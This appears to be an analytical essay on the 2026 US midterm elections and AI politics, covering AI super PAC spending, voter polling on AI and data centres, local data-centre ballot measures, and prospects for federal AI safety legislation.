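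Safety groups may gain influence even if their money changed no election results. Before the general election, White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that whichever side won would use its victories as a kind of threat to other candidates. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear industry super PACs less after Graham's defeat. Politicians could react this way because they believe the record of wins and losses, whether or not it is good evidence that the spending changed results.

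### What voters were worried about

In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but other polls suggested that almost nobody voted mainly on AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites two from October. In a New York Times/Siena poll, less than 0.5 per cent of people named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, while 22 per cent named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 per cent chose AI as the country's most important problem.

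These findings are compatible because the questions differ. A voter can call many things a major factor but can name only one as the most important. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about an electricity bill and someone who feared human extinction could have given the same answer. The 56 per cent therefore doesn't show how many voters worried about catastrophe.

The campaigns' own messages suggest that the electricity bill mattered more. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic advertisements attacked the technology industry. It found only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Most of the new ones linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, although some dealt with AI's dangers, children's safety or health insurers that use AI to refuse care. Tech Oversight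 argued that so many campaigns would not have paid for this message without testing it first. That is reasonable evidence that the message helped Democrats, but it does not show that a warning about losing control of AI would have helped them too.

Democratic leaders encouraged this focus. Parties are not allowed to coordinate with super PACs, so they publish suggested messages on public web pages, in what campaign staff call a "red box". Hashim and colleagues reported that almost half of the House Democratic campaign committee's messages for key races mentioned AI and data centres. The messages particularly attacked Republicans for supporting $80 billion in tax breaks for data centre developers. After the election, Hendrix (2026) collected winners' victory speeches in *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*. Brown told his supporters, "I do not work for data centers",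 and Andrews promised that local people, not billionaires or data centre companies, would make decisions about their communities.

Local votes on data centres were even more one-sided. Voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 ballot measures in ten states, nearly half of them in Ohio. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that Edgewater, Florida, banned data centres in its city charter, and that Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating limits for large developers seeking tax breaks. Other places voted for temporary moratoriums.

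Residents had local reasons to support these measures. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, told Newsweek that builders had received tax breaks while voters paid more for electricity and had trouble getting water. A local ban does little to prevent a catastrophe if the company can build the same data centre in the next county. Measures like these tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry about a project, so the 40 results overstate how much support they would get nationwide. Still, a Gallup poll in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

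These votes could still slow AI development. Hashim quoted a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Such a delay would help advocates who want more time, even if nobody who voted for it was thinking about superintelligence. But a local moratorium does not require a company to test its models or let anyone inspect them, and developers may build abroad instead.

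Some candidates did campaign on catastrophic risk. A Montana advertisement featured Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed called advanced AI "the existential crisis of our time", proposed banning superintelligence and won his Senate race. His victory suggests a politician can take that position and still win, though many Democrats who never mentioned the subject won in the same wave.

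Polls taken outside the election also found fear of catastrophe. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cited a September poll in which 17 per cent of Trump voters and 17 per cent of Harris voters thought AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity. In another poll, 60 per cent of voters believed that AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. Many Americans therefore share safety advocates' main concern, but there is little evidence that it decided how they voted in November.

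### Supporting both parties

Public First had set out to make AI safety a cause for both parties, but the voters its Republican candidates needed were mostly voting for Democrats. Its results look like the national results. Stan cited Fortune's finding that, in the closest races, most Republicans supported by either side's AI super PACs lost. That counts against the idea that voters were punishing Republicans specifically for taking the industry's money, because Republicans backed by safety money also did badly.

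The result in Alabama's second district shows the limits of Public First's spending. The group spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win the Republican primary, but he lost to the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, even though the state had redrawn the district to favour Republicans. Ricketts won in Nebraska, but he has more reason to feel indebted to the crypto network Fairshake than to Public First. Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his general-election opponent, while Public First spent only $263,000 on his primary.

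Public First spent money on candidates who will not be in Congress, and critics can fault the strategy for that. It chose many of them in primaries, months before anyone knew how large the wave would be, and a group that waits to see which party is winning can't build ties with both. It would also be wrong to count only friendly winners. Leading the Future spent $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a Republican co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, which suggests that a Republican can sponsor a safety bill without becoming the industry's target.

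Advocates still need Republican votes. Democrats will have 54 to 56 senators, depending on late results in Alaska and Mississippi, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoes a bill, two-thirds of each house must vote to override him. Even if every Democrat voted to override, it would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and 32 in the House, assuming Democrats have 56 senators and the 258 House seats NBC projected.

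### A mandate, or dependence on Democrats

Hashim gave the most hopeful reading of the results. He accepted that AI had not decided the election but thought Congress would probably pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027. He expected mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and less preemption of state laws, and thought strict liability for developers or moratoriums on data centres might also be possible. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributed Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

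Hashim's forecast depends on Trump signing such a law. Hashim thought Trump might sign because Trump hates losing and might replace the advisers who had led him into an unpopular position. He also expected AI companies to soften their opposition as they prepared for a possible Democratic president. These reasons are plausible, but Trump's recent behaviour is mixed. In mid-September he complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and two weeks later he signed a safety accord with the industry.

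Others expected Democrats to disagree among themselves. Irwin and colleagues pointed out that the Democrats who won were very different from one another and had little consensus on AI. They thought voters would judge the party in 2028 by whether its AI policies had affected their daily lives. A member who promised cheaper electricity can satisfy those voters without passing a rule for frontier developers. Tech Oversight, which openly wants Democrats to win, warned that returning to Silicon Valley fundraisers and light regulation would betray the party's promises and lose it support in 2028.

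Safety advocates may again find most of their support in one party while a Republican is president. They are better placed than in 2023 in one respect, because Congress may now give them a statute instead of an executive order. But Trump can veto a statute, whereas he had no power over Biden's order until he took office.

Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (2026) that his party had lost ground on AI safety and could win the issue by 2028 if Congress wrote Trump's September accord into law. This reading would suit advocates who want support from both parties. Because Spicer worked for Trump, opponents can't easily dismiss him as an ally of Biden's advisers. Making the accord's promise of outside audits binding would give advocates part of what SB 1047 tried to secure, and Trump would only have to sign a law based on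 his own agreement. However, Spicer does not speak for Republican leaders or the White House.

### Plans for 2028

All the networks say they will continue but have announced few details. Leading the Future said it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would "show who actually cares". It ended the campaign with more than $20 million, enough to matter early in the next one, but raising more may be harder. Hashim and Irwin reported that it received no new donations in the third quarter and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation after staff objected. A spokesman for another donor, the investor Ron Conway, said Conway regretted giving at all. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

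Hashim and Irwin expect Leading the Future to return with a much more partisan plan. It had tried to win allies in both parties but alienated some of its Democratic donors. If it concentrates on Republicans, Public First will find it harder to persuade Republican candidates that supporting safety rules is worth the risk.

Brad Carson, who leads Public First, claimed after the election that "We showed our might". He had earlier described politics as "stitching together intense voters", even if they are a small part of the electorate. Hashim and colleagues compared this with gun safety and abortion, which few voters rank among their top issues but which can still swing elections. The comparison is useful for a movement whose main issue also ranks low in the polls. But gun safety and abortion have supporters who vote on them year after year, and Public First has so far shown mainly that it can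 raise money.

Guardrails Alliance says its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic". If it succeeds, candidates may also refuse money from Public First, because much of it comes from Anthropic and its staff. The two groups were on the same side of most arguments about regulation in 2026, but in 2028 Guardrails Alliance could attack candidates whom Public First supports.
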